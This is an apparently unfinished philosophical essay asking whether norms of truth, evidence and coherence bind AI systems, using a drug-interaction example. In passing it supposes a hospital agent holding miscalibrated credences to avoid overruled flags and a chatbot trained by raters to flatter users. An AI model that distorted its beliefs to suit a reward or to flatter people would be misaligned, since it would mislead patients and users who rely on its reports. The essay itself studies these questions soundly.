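# What makes norms of belief and confidence binding on AI systems

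## What it means for a norm on belief to bind an AI system

An epistemic norm is a rule, based on truth or evidence, about what to believe, how confident to be or how to change one's mind. Two examples are "believe what the evidence supports" and "do not believe both a claim and its denial". People hold one another to these norms all the time. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, calls decrying some beliefs and commending others a pervasive practice.

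People now apply these norms to AI systems too, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has written it a constitution that sets out "high standards of honesty", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists calibration among the headings. (A calibrated system is right on about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence.) Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, calls for a broader set of explicit principles, open to challenge, for how AI systems form and express beliefs.

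People have obvious reasons to want AI systems to follow norms of belief and confidence, but it is harder to say whether a system itself has any reason to comply, and where such a reason would come from. Philosophers have long asked the same about human beings, and some of their answers depend on facts about people that may not be true of a language model.

### Belief, credence and the norms on them

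In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) treat a belief as an attitude in which an agent, human or artificial, takes a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a whole sentence states, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Belief also comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) includes credence, which he calls "subjective probability", with belief and desire among the attitudes to propositions, and argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in these terms. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France means believing it very strongly, which is different from believing that there is a 99% chance of it.

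A language model is full of probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and those are not yet credences in anything. Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge. Put to the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability it gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" or "indeed". Call the sum as(p). Do the same for the ways of dissenting and call that sum ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

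cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The division drops the evasive answers. Suppose the question is whether two drugs interact, and the model gives 0.72 to assent, 0.18 to dissent and the remaining 0.10 to remarks about not being a doctor. Its credence that the drugs interact is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. (The measure captures only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues concede.)

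If the same system is then asked whether it is true that the two drugs do *not* interact, and its assent and dissent are equal, at 0.45 each, its credence that they do not interact is 0.5. So the system has credence 0.8 that the drugs interact and 0.5 that they do not. The definition allows this, and Hofweber and colleagues intend it to. They think a rational believer's assent to a negated claim should match its dissent from the plain one, but that something can fall short of this and still be a believer.

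What is wrong with the two numbers depends on the norm one applies. Some norms concern a single belief. Under a truth norm, a belief is correct only if it is true, and the natural extension to credences is that confidence should be near 1 in truths and near 0 in falsehoods. If the drugs do interact, 0.8 is fairly good, but 0.5 in the false claim that they do not is much too high. Under an evidence norm, one would compare each number with what the trials and case reports support. A belief can meet the evidence norm but violate the truth norm, as when a doctor relies on a careful but misleading study and ends up with a false belief that her evidence justified.

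Coherence norms apply to combinations of beliefs. The logical kind forbids believing both a proposition and its negation. The probabilistic kind requires credences to obey the laws of probability, including cr(not-p) = 1 − cr(p). Here the two credences add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Anyone can see this fault without knowing pharmacology, and for the same reason the norm doesn't help in deciding which figure to change. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 would satisfy it, and so would 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the drugs do in the body.

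Revision norms govern how credences should change over time. The best known is to update by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the system had started with coherent credences of 0.8 that the drugs interact and 0.2 that they do not, and then read a trial whose result is three times as likely if they do not interact as if they do. The trial would cut the odds in favour of an interaction from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, which is a credence of about 0.57. A system that stayed at 0.8 would violate this norm, even if its credences added up to 1 at every moment.

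Each of these norms can serve as an evaluation or a prescription, a distinction that Ma and Valton borrow from earlier work on epistemic norms. An evaluative norm is about what is good or bad in a belief, and a prescriptive norm is about what one ought to believe. For example, someone could call 0.8 and 0.5 a bad pair of credences without holding that the system ought to have a different pair.

### What a norm requires, and why anyone should comply

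In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard distinguishes two kinds of question about norms. A norm-question is about what a norm requires, such as whether it is always wrong to believe a falsehood. A source-question is about why one should comply, and so about where the norm's authority comes from. A philosopher can answer either question while staying neutral on the other.

Loi's work on bias concerns which norm is correct, a question one could settle without knowing whether a language model has a reason to follow that norm. In a preregistered study, he had chat systems rate short political arguments under different bylines. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a mean rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when the same text was attributed to the College Republicans. On one view, this difference is plainly a fault, because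 an argument's strength depends only on its reasoning. Loi replies that ignoring the source is also a policy that needs defending. He argues that when nobody can check a claim directly, the speaker's identity and what they stand to lose by making the claim are relevant evidence, though he still wants that judgement kept separate from the score for the argument's merits.

A norm has binding force when it gives its subject a reason to comply, and does not merely sort those who comply from those who don't. Suppose that etiquette forbids a guest to eat before the host does. A diabetic guest whose blood sugar is falling knows the rule and agrees that it would be rude to start, but she has excellent reason to start anyway. Eating first is still rude by the rule's standard, but the rule lacks binding force, at least in this case.

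Chess has far more exact standards, but there is still a gap between the correct move and what a player ought to do. In *The Game of Belief*, Maguire and Woods (2020) imagine a friendly game in which a passer-by threatens to punch a player on the nose if she advances her knight to f4. The move may be the best on the board. Stockfish, a chess program, can score it, and the threat doesn't affect the score. But whether she ought to make the move depends on how much the game means to her and how much she minds being punched. Maguire and Woods call facts about position and material "correctness-based" reasons, because they settle which move is correct. They reserve "authoritative" for the reasons that settle what a person just plain ought to do.

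They claim that belief works the same way. Evidence settles which belief is correct, and practical reasons settle whether one ought to have it. They point out that a correct belief about how many times the letter "e" appears in a paragraph has little use. Many philosophers think this view treats evidence much too casually, and *Why Belief is No Game* (2021) replies to it directly. Whoever is right about people, the comparison shows that a standard can be perfectly clear and still leave open whether anyone has reason to meet it.

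A thing can also be outside a norm altogether. Hofweber and colleagues use a toaster to explain the difference between being arational and being irrational. A toaster is arational because it has no beliefs, so norms of rationality do not apply to it and it cannot fail them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms do apply to her and she fails them. Someone who complains that a language model "isn't rational" could mean either, and the two complaints need different evidence. Inconsistent answers would be evidence that the model is irrational only after someone had shown that the norms apply to it.

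A model might have internal states that count as correct or incorrect and still have no reason to be in the correct ones. Etiquette applies to a dinner guest, and a knight move can be judged by the rules of chess, but neither fact alone gives anyone a reason to follow the rules.

### The trouble with wants

For people, a ready answer to the source-question is that true beliefs help them get what they want. Someone who wants to cross a frozen lake is more likely to succeed with accurate beliefs about the ice. Côté-Bouchard calls the general view source-instrumentalism. On this view, we have reason to conform to epistemic norms because, and insofar as, doing so is a means to our ends. Even an end that is neither lofty nor intellectual, such as being recognized as a top scientist, can provide such a reason.

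If the system with credences of 0.8 and 0.5 wants nothing, then accuracy about the two drugs cannot be a means to anything it wants, and the ready answer fails. It is unclear whether a language model wants anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the behaviour of language models in game environments suggests the rich plans of action that a psychology of beliefs and desires requires, but that the data are "not decisive".

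Doubt about whether an AI system has desires can also lead to doubt about whether it has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an influential definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which part of believing something is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On that definition, a system without desires has no beliefs either, so it has nothing for epistemic norms to govern. However, *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have both.

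There is no consensus on whether AI systems have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that every claim that these models have something like human belief meets an equally forceful dismissal. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by introducing the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an observer can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p, whether or not it really believes p. Ma and Valton think AI systems do have beliefs, but suspect that their argument would lose little if they had to speak of "belief-like states" instead.

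Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is less satisfied with this reasoning, which could also credit ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that turned its users' remarks back into questions, with a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. We can predict what a model will answer about two drugs without deciding this, but we may have to decide it to determine whether norms of belief bind the model. If truth norms follow from the nature of belief, they may not apply to a state that only resembles belief.

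### Three systems and two drugs

Much also depends on how developers made the system. They train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they run a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical weights, through text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. They gradually adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a pre-trained or base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as good at continuing text in plausible ways but unable to follow instructions reliably. In fine-tuning, the developers train the same network further, first on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on human judgements. People rate the model's answers, and the developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores new answers. They then adjust the first model's weights to favour answers that score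 well. Raters can reward an answer for being helpful, concise or true.

This section distinguishes three systems. The *predictor* is only a pre-trained model. The *chat model* is the same network after fine-tuning on human ratings. The *agent* is a fine-tuned model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a search engine and access to files. In this example, all three have the same credences, 0.8 that the drugs interact and 0.5 that they do not.

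The clash in the predictor may accurately reflect its sources. Leaflets warn about the combination, people on forums say they have taken both for years, and the two ways of putting the question resemble different parts of that material. Hofweber and colleagues hold that such a model's internal states are correct insofar as they help it predict text, so a clash inherited from clashing text is not a failure of rationality. They class pre-trained models as generally arational. One can question the inference from how developers trained a model to what its states are for, and Millière and Buckner warn against the related mistake of inferring that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Still, if nobody relies on the predictor's two numbers, it is hard to name anyone for whom they are bad.

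Users clearly have reasons to want a coherent chat model, but it takes a further argument to show that the model has a reason of its own to be coherent. Suppose one patient asks whether two drugs interact and is told that they probably do, while another asks whether it's true that the same two drugs don't interact and is told the chance is about even. This inconsistency is bad for the patients who rely on the model and for the company that sold them the service. A thermometer that reads two degrees low is likewise bad for the nurse who trusts it, but nobody concludes that the thermometer has a reason to read higher.

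Incoherent credences can cause an AI agent to make mistakes in its work. Suppose a hospital has an agent check patients' prescriptions, with instructions to flag a pair of drugs when its credence that they interact is above 0.7 and to clear the pair when its credence that they don't is at least 0.5. If its credences meet both thresholds, it will flag and clear the same pair. If the agent has the goal of checking the prescriptions correctly, its credences interfere with its own goal, and something is wrong for the agent, much as it would be for a pharmacist. If it only behaves as though it has that goal, the harm is only to the hospital.

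The hospital's engineers could stop the contradiction by dividing each credence by 1.3, which gives about 0.62 and 0.38. The agent would then *conform* to the coherence norm, meaning that its credences would be as the norm requires. To *follow* the norm, it would have to keep its credences in order because of the norm or the reasons behind it, and a rescaling step that the engineers added is no evidence that it does. Rescaling also doesn't make the credences accurate. If the drugs do interact, it lowers the agent's credence in the truth from 0.8 to 0.62, and neither of the hospital's rules then applies to the pair.

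## The view that goals make the norms binding

Epistemic instrumentalism is the usual name for the view that we have reason to follow epistemic norms because doing so serves our ends. Buckley (2021), in *Varieties of epistemic instrumentalism*, notes that its many versions all accept that considerations bearing on the truth are reasons for belief, and trace the force of these reasons to our ends.

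Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, offer a rough schema, which comes to this:

A consideration is a reason for an agent to believe a claim if and only if believing the claim on the basis of that consideration promotes one of the agent's goals.

Suppose the result of a drug trial (C) supports the claim that two drugs interact (p). The "if" half of the schema implies that a pharmacist who wants to keep her patients safe has a reason to believe p when she reads the trial. The "only if" half implies that someone with no goal that the belief would promote has no reason to believe p, however good the trial was. Most objections to instrumentalism concern the "only if" half.

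Instrumentalists don't need to posit a special kind of reason. Anyone who accepts that wanting coffee gives a person some reason to walk to the café already accepts the kind they use. Their view may also explain why truth matters, instead of treating its importance as a basic fact. The philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of how we ought to form beliefs "a branch of engineering", a technology for finding truth. But one could just as well design a technology for producing false beliefs, and instrumentalists still have to explain why a technology for finding truth is better.

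### From desires to truth

Hilary Kornblith tried to explain what makes these norms binding in his 1993 paper *Epistemic Normativity*. As McGrath presents the argument in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, if a being has desires of any kind and uses its beliefs to weigh the pros and cons of possible actions, true beliefs will generally help it fulfil those desires. It therefore has a practical reason to want true beliefs, and so to want ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce true ones.

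Kornblith gives the example of choosing between two toasters. The buyer has to work out what would follow from each purchase, decide how much she values those results and do some arithmetic. If her beliefs about these things are true, she will learn which toaster serves her interests better. This holds whether she cares about price or evenly browned toast, and even if she doesn't care about truth for its own sake.

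Kornblith's argument doesn't apply to a being without desires, or to one that never uses beliefs to choose between actions. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, imagines a "Zen Boltzmann brain", which forms by chance in a void and has no body and none of our goals. He has no strong intuition about whether anything compels this brain to conform to epistemic norms, but he would bet that nothing does. Kornblith's argument gives no reason to think otherwise.

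McGrath thinks the argument establishes less than it seems to, even for beings with desires. He compares the truth norm with a rival that Kornblith attributes to the philosopher Stephen Stich, which is to form beliefs in whatever way best serves what you value. Kornblith had assumed that a mind built on the rival norm would believe mostly falsehoods and so be bad at getting what it wanted. McGrath replies that it might believe the truth about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters, and believe falsehoods only where they help it get what it wants, perhaps about its own popularity or about politics. If people could form beliefs this selectively, their desires might give them more reason to do that than to seek the truth about everything. McGrath says we need empirical evidence on whether they can. The evidence could be different for an AI system, since its makers can decide topic by topic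 which answers to reward.

### Evidence about things one doesn't care about

In 2003 Thomas Kelly raised what became the best-known objection to instrumentalism. He doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and having a true belief about it wouldn't help him achieve any of his goals. But if he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it, just as he would if he had gone looking. Instrumentalists seem committed to denying that he has this reason, which is why philosophers call this the "too few reasons" objection.

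In a related case, which Willoughby takes from Côté-Bouchard, Max has missed the finale of his favourite television series and wants to avoid learning how it ends. A colleague comes up to him in the morning shouting that character X died. Max would much rather not believe it, but he seems to have an excellent reason to. (Müller and Díaz treat such cases separately, since Max isn't indifferent to the ending at all.)

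Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: that the reason to follow the evidence applies to everyone, that it depends on goals, and that reasons that depend on goals never apply to everyone. Many instrumentalists reject the last claim. Some say that everyone has the goal of believing the truth, but Kelly reports that he has no such general goal, and it is hard to insist that he must have one.

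Others say that a true belief on any subject helps with any goal, because beliefs are connected. The philosopher Mark Schroeder suggested that a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to further mistakes until somebody has trouble buying shoes. Sharadin finds this incredible. He imagines that he wants a coffee and has woken up believing, on no evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday. A few minutes later a colleague shows him that he is wrong, and he drops the belief. It is hard to see how never having held it would have helped him get the coffee.

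Another reply is that following the evidence is a good general policy for anyone with goals, and that this policy may supply a reason in every case, including the trivial ones. McGrath compares this to wearing a seatbelt. He has good reason to wear one as a general policy, and he feels some pressure to do so even when only moving his car from the driveway to a quiet street. But the reason in that case is weak, and a little discomfort could outweigh it. Evidence that rules out a claim is a very strong reason not to believe it, and a policy can't supply that strength in this way.

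McGrath also thinks that appealing to policies misdescribes our reasons. Suppose he believes that his cat is outside, and then his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf. If asked why he changed his mind, he would mention what his wife said, and it would be odd to bring up the general benefits of true belief. He concludes that Kornblith has explained why we should care about accuracy in general, but not why a piece of evidence is a reason for a particular belief. Worsnip raises a simpler objection in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*. If all that matters is advancing my goals, he asks, why should the usual benefits of following the evidence give me a reason to follow it when doing so clearly won't help?

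The instrumentalists Sharadin and Willoughby concede that not everyone has a reason to follow the evidence. Sharadin says such reasons are merely widespread. We rarely meet anyone who lacks one, and when we seem to, we have usually overlooked some interest of theirs that the truth would serve. It is unsurprising, then, that we talk as though everyone had one.

Willoughby explains why the reason is so widespread by comparing accuracy with health. Some people value health for its own sake, but most of us have reason to be healthy because health helps with almost everything else, from careers to dancing. He calls health an *embedded* goal. A person can have such a goal without wanting it or even thinking of it. A child in her first game of chess wants to win, and so has the embedded goal of controlling the centre, even if no one has told her to do so. In Willoughby's view, conforming to epistemic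 norms is an embedded goal of almost everyone, because it helps people find food, make long-term plans and earn the trust of others.

This gives Willoughby a quick answer about Max. If Max refuses to believe his colleague, the colleague may feel distrusted or angry, and Max presumably cares about that. The harder case is an idealized Max whose only goal is to believe that character X didn't die. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reason to believe the colleague. If this Max keeps denying that he has any evidence of the death, Willoughby would call him arational about the matter, like the toaster, rather than epistemically rational or irrational. Most philosophers would disagree, but Willoughby thinks they are applying a good rule of thumb to a creature unlike those it developed for.

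This is the most defensible form of instrumentalism, because it concedes very little about humans. But Worsnip's complaint may still apply to it. Someone who knows that health won't help with anything they want today can ask why they should eat their vegetables today, and the same question arises about following the evidence.

### Two surveys on indifference

Müller and Díaz tested whether people without philosophical training share Kelly's judgement. Each participant read one of three stories. In one, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a friend she knows to be very reliable grabs her by the shoulders and tells her it is milk. In another, a woman passes a sign saying which family gave a tree to the city. In the third, a woman overhears two strangers settling a bet about the 323rd entry in a phone directory.

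Participants first answered four true-or-false questions on whether they accepted the story as Kelly would describe it. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including the statement that the character ought to believe what she had just learned.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 189 | 301 |
| Rejected at least one part of the set-up | 109 | 174 |
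| Said the character preferred true to false beliefs on the topic | 69 | 106 |
| Denied that she had reliable information | 50 | 65 |
| Participants in the main analysis | 88 | 152 |
| Mean agreement that she ought to believe it | 5.50 | 5.63 |

For the main analysis, Müller and Díaz dropped anyone who said that the character was interested in the topic, preferred true beliefs about it or lacked reliable information. They kept those who thought she had other goals that a true belief would promote, since many instrumentalists also think she has such goals. The remaining participants tended to agree with Kelly. But about 58% of participants in each study had rejected some part of his description, which suggests that convincing cases of complete indifference are hard to construct. Sharadin and Willoughby would expect both results, because they think real indifference is rare and that we judge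 as though evidence always gave a reason. The ratings therefore cannot be used to tell whether they or Kelly are right.

Müller and Díaz also used the surveys to compare possible explanations of the judgement that the character ought to believe. When they considered all the explanations together, only one predicted whether a participant made that judgement, namely the statement that she should prefer, or should develop a preference, to believe in line with the available information. They see this as support for instrumentalists who base epistemic reasons on the goals that people *should* have.

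However, the statement doesn't specify why she should have the preference, and a participant might have thought that she should simply because one ought to follow the evidence. Müller and Díaz doubt this reading, partly because participants agreed less with a statement that she ought to follow the evidence whatever anyone prefers. They did so in the first study, with averages of 4.39 for this statement and 4.99 for the one about preferences. But in the second study, which used new wording, the averages were 4.82 and 4.70, a slight difference in the other direction.

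### Worsnip's case against goals

Worsnip argues that no choice of goal will give instrumentalists the reasons they need. A goal of believing truths in general would give him reason to gather evidence about how many unicycles there are in Mexico City, and he plainly has no significant reason to do that. Particular goals, such as finding out when the café opens or living a long life, would give him too few reasons. If someone showed him strong evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City, it seems that he would have reason to believe it, even though nothing he wants depends on the number.

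Practical goals raise another problem for instrumentalists. Suppose you have good evidence that you may soon lose your job. Believing it would help you start looking for another, but it would also provoke your anxiety disorder. Both effects bear on your goals, and in that respect they are reasons of the same kind. An instrumentalist then has trouble explaining why only the first seems relevant to what you ought to believe, in the ordinary sense of "ought" where evidence determines the answer.

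Worsnip also describes a bargain in which an angel will let you perfectly discern the truth about everything else if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting would serve nearly any goal you have, including the goal of believing truths. Worsnip agrees that trying to acquire the belief might make sense, but says that the belief itself would still be irrational. This seems a harder case for Willoughby than the unicycle case. He can attribute our judgement about an idealized Max to how strange Max is, but the person the angel approaches has the usual variety of goals, and the false belief would serve nearly all of them.

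One response is to read claims about epistemic reasons as hypothetical. Saying that someone has an epistemic reason to believe in the unicycles would then mean only that she would have a real reason to believe in them if she had the goal of believing the truth. Worsnip replies that one could define "counter-epistemic" reasons in the same way, as the reasons she would have if she aimed at falsehood. Defining epistemic reasons this way classifies beliefs but doesn't give anyone a reason to hold them. If the two kinds of reason have the same standing, ignoring the evidence is no worse than ignoring a counter-epistemic reason.

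Worsnip holds that evidence gives a reason for belief by showing that a claim merits belief, much as a tiger baring its teeth merits fear. You have good reason to fear the tiger even if your fear makes an attack more likely. He also denies that instrumentalism is less mysterious than his view. "If your evidence supports p, you have a strong reason to believe p" and "if believing p would further your goals, you have a strong reason to believe p" are claims of the same form, and each side takes one of them as basic. The choice matters for a system that has beliefs but no goals, because on Worsnip's account evidence could still give it reasons.

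### Whose goals could serve for an AI system?

These philosophers write mostly about people, and occasionally about corals or aliens, so applying instrumentalism to AI takes further argument. The relevant goals could belong to the system, its users or its developer.

Suppose the hospital's agent does have goals of its own, which is disputed. If it wants dangerous prescriptions to be caught, trial results give it reasons, as they do the pharmacist. But suppose its goal is instead to have as few flags as possible overruled, and the hospital's pharmacists routinely approve this pair of drugs. The evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that the drugs interact, but the agent flags the pair whenever its credence is above 0.7, so a credence of 0.3 would serve its goal better. It would have reason to be right about the pharmacists and wrong about the drugs, which is the selective pattern McGrath described.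 A person in this job would usually have other goals that favour the truth, such as not harming patients, but an agent with a single task might not.

A chat model's users have goals, and a falsehood would sometimes serve those goals better than the truth. For example, a patient who has already taken two drugs might ask a model whether they interact. The interaction, if there is one, will be mild, but worrying about it will keep her awake all night. Her interests may give someone a reason to tell her that the drugs don't interact. But her interests don't make it useful for the model to have low confidence that the drugs interact, since it would need an accurate view of them to judge that the lie was harmless. A pharmacist who asks the same model the same question wants an accurate estimate. If users' goals decided which answers the model had reason to give, the same evidence would count in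 one conversation and not in the next.

A developer has reason to care about the truth on many more subjects than a private person does. Kelly can ignore Russell's handedness and Worsnip can ignore the unicycles, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can't predict which subjects its customers will ask about. It therefore has a commercial reason to want accuracy on almost every subject, which is close to the general goal that Kelly says he lacks. But it wants accuracy only so far as customers will pay for it. If they prefer to hear that their business plans are brilliant, the company has a reason to build a model that overrates those plans, even if the model is accurate on other subjects.

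A further question is whether someone else's goal can give the *system* a reason. Willoughby rejects a similar proposal, that people have epistemic reasons because their communities have epistemic goals. He says that belonging to a community with sexist ends gives him no reason to pursue them, but that he does have a reason to help the philosophical community understand the world, because he wants to help. By the same reasoning, a patient's goals give the chat model a reason if the model has the goal of helping her, and the reason then comes from the model's own goal. If it has no such goal, the patient has a reason to look for a better source and the company has a reason to fix its product, but the model has no reason to do anything.

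An instrumentalist could say that the model *ought* to have the goal of helping its users, whether or not it does. This would match the explanation that did best in the surveys. But McGrath points out that anyone who appeals to goals we should have must explain why we should have them. For a person, the reason might come from her other goals. For a system without goals, it would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from morality, and then goals would no longer be what makes the norm binding.

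If the predictor has no goals, then according to instrumentalism it has no reason to change its credences of 0.8 and 0.5. Its developers may have no reason to change them either, because they want it to predict text, and a good prediction of a forum post by someone who wrongly thinks the drugs are safe together will repeat the mistake. The chat model's developer and users do have reasons to want a consistent answer, but the model itself has a reason to give one only if it has a goal, such as helping them, that consistency would promote.

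The case for having its own reason to follow the coherence norm is strongest for the agent, since its credences make it both flag and clear the same pair of drugs. But if its goal is only to check prescriptions correctly, a small change in its credences would be enough. If the drugs do interact and the agent lowers its credence that they don't from 0.5 to 0.4, it will correctly flag the pair without clearing it. Its two credences will still add up to 1.2, which violates the norm, but its goal gives it no reason to correct them further unless another prescription or task depends on it.

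## The view that training and design give a system the function of tracking truth

A heart can function badly even though it has no goals. Perhaps we can also explain what is wrong with a false belief without appealing to goals. Several philosophers have developed this idea by asking what gives something a function.

Hearts pump blood, and they also make a regular thumping noise, but only pumping is a function of the heart. On a popular account, this is because pumping explains why there are hearts now. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts, and the noise made no difference. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, gives a definition that comes to this:

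An item has the function of doing F if and only if it exists now partly because its ancestors did F and selection favoured items of that type for doing F.

This makes malfunction possible. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and fails at it, because it descends from hearts that were selected for pumping. A rock on a hillside tends to roll down, but rolling isn't its function, so a rock that stays put isn't malfunctioning. Something can have a function that it rarely fulfills. Sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs, though Graham puts their success rate at about one in a billion. But there must have been some success in the past for the function to exist.

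An item can also work as it should without fulfilling its function. Graham's example is a car on a garage lift, which may be in perfect order but can't take anyone anywhere.

### Functions without desires

Ruth Millikan applied this account of functions to knowledge in 1984. As Graham presents her view, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true because the process that formed it has the function of forming true beliefs and was working normally in normal conditions.

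Graham uses the same ideas to explain *warrant*, his term for what puts a belief on a good route to truth and knowledge. He distinguishes five grades. To have the lowest, a belief must come from a process that is working normally, has the function of reliably forming true beliefs, and does reliably form them in normal conditions. The believer need not be in those conditions now. Suppose aliens put a woman's brain in a vat and feed it false signals. Her belief that she is looking at a tree is false, but it still has this grade of warrant because her visual system is working as it did when it acquired its function.

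On this view, the norms of belief don't depend on what the believer wants. *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen 2020) describes a similar view held by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Burge thinks that truth is the function of belief whatever the believer's aims are, and that the resulting norms apply even to someone who has never thought about them. This view can handle Kelly's example. Kelly doesn't care whether Russell was left-handed, but if he gets it wrong, a process whose function is to form true beliefs has failed.

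However, Graham says that these norms are standards of evaluation, not guides to conduct. The nurse's inaccurate thermometer also fails at its function, so such a failure doesn't by itself show that a system has a reason to do better.

A process can have a function without having evolved. In *Epistemic Entitlement*, Graham requires only that reliably forming true beliefs partly explains why the process persists. He also draws on the philosopher Justin Garson, who thinks that selection can give something a function even if it doesn't reproduce. For example, the brain keeps some neurons because of what they do and prunes others, and a learner keeps behaviour that worked.

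Training a neural network looks similar to evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a network's weights get their function from their role in reducing error during training. Biological mutation is random, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower error, but they doubt that this matters, since both processes create a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They don't discuss another difference, which is that Garson's account requires a population of rival items, and pre-training usually adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. Fine-tuning on ratings fits his account better, because the model produces many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

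### Why a predictor might have no beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues appeal to function to argue that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model has internal states that represent the world, but some representations aren't beliefs. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my imagining isn't defective just because it is false. If I *believe* that I am the head chef, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. They conclude that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and that a state without this standard isn't a belief.

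They then ask what function the internal states of a pre-trained model have. Developers train the model only to assign the right probabilities to possible next tokens, so its states are correct insofar as they help it do that. Because the standard for these states is not truth, they are not beliefs.

A model might predict text by building up a picture of the world and of the people who write about it. Hofweber and colleagues don't think this would give the model the function of tracking truth. The picture might be true, and its truth might help the model predict text, but a false and simpler picture could sometimes predict the text better and would then fully serve its purpose.

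They think further training can change what the states are for. If raters reward truthful answers, fine-tuning selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of their standard of correctness. A camera could have the same effect if it makes the model's states respond to what is in front of the camera. So could pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that only happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

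Once truth is the standard, logical coherence follows. A claim and its denial can't both be true, so a model that believes both must have at least one defective belief.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think coherence is required of a pre-trained model. Its training text is full of contradictions, and a model that captures the text properly should reflect them, so making it coherent would make it worse at its task. People, by contrast, learn from the world itself, which contains no contradictions even when their evidence about it conflicts.

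This moves rather quickly from contradictions in the text to contradictions in the model. A court reporter can take down two witnesses who contradict each other without contradicting herself. A predictor could likewise represent one author as warning about the two drugs and another as calling them safe, which is consistent and probably better for predicting what each will write next. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that makes this more plausible. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and found that the networks' internal activity encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. So learning to predict can produce orderly estimates of what generated the data. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since they need only say that coherence isn't *required* of a predictor, so nothing would be wrong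 with an incoherent representation that predicted the text equally well.

### Two functions in one model

Fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model learned in pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a chat model is still required to model its training text, and is now also required to be truthful. These requirements conflict when the text is incoherent. If the chat model then gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing at truthfulness or succeeding at modelling the text, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

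To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how incoherent the training text was. That isn't possible for current models, because their training text is enormous and checking even simple logical formulas for consistency quickly becomes intractable as the formulas get longer. Hofweber and his co-authors therefore helped train a new model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. They report that the model's internal probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text, and say this largely supports the view that rational norms are effective in language models. But a system that only modeled its text would show the same pattern, so the result seems to be at least as good evidence for the predictive function.

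A chat model also may not keep its old function of predicting text. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there for that purpose, and it seems to lose that function if we use it for something else. A company that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may repurpose the network in the same way. Any leftover incoherence would then be a defect, because the network would no longer have another function that could excuse it. But if functions come from selection, the old one probably survives, since much of the network has its current form because that form once helped predict text.

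### Designers' purposes and training history

Hofweber and colleagues treat both training and design as sources of function. They say that fine-tuning selects states for truthfulness, but when they discuss curated text, they appeal to the model's purpose. Suppose that two companies pre-train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is cheap. The networks go through the same adjustments and end up with the same weights. But if the designers' purpose is decisive, the first network may have beliefs and the second may not.

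Graham accepts that conscious design can give things functions. Planes have the function of flying because people build them to fly. A designed object can even have a function that nothing like it has ever fulfilled, as with the many early aircraft that never left the ground, whereas functions that come from selection require past success.

Suppose a chatbot's developers want it to be truthful, but its raters reward flattery. When it flatters users, it fails at the function it has by design but fulfills the one it has by selection. Most users would probably prefer the first description. But a function that comes from design depends on other people's purposes, and those seem to give reasons to the company rather than to the model. Selection is a better basis for saying that the standard belongs to the system itself, but then we have to accept whatever standard training selected for.

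### What raters reward

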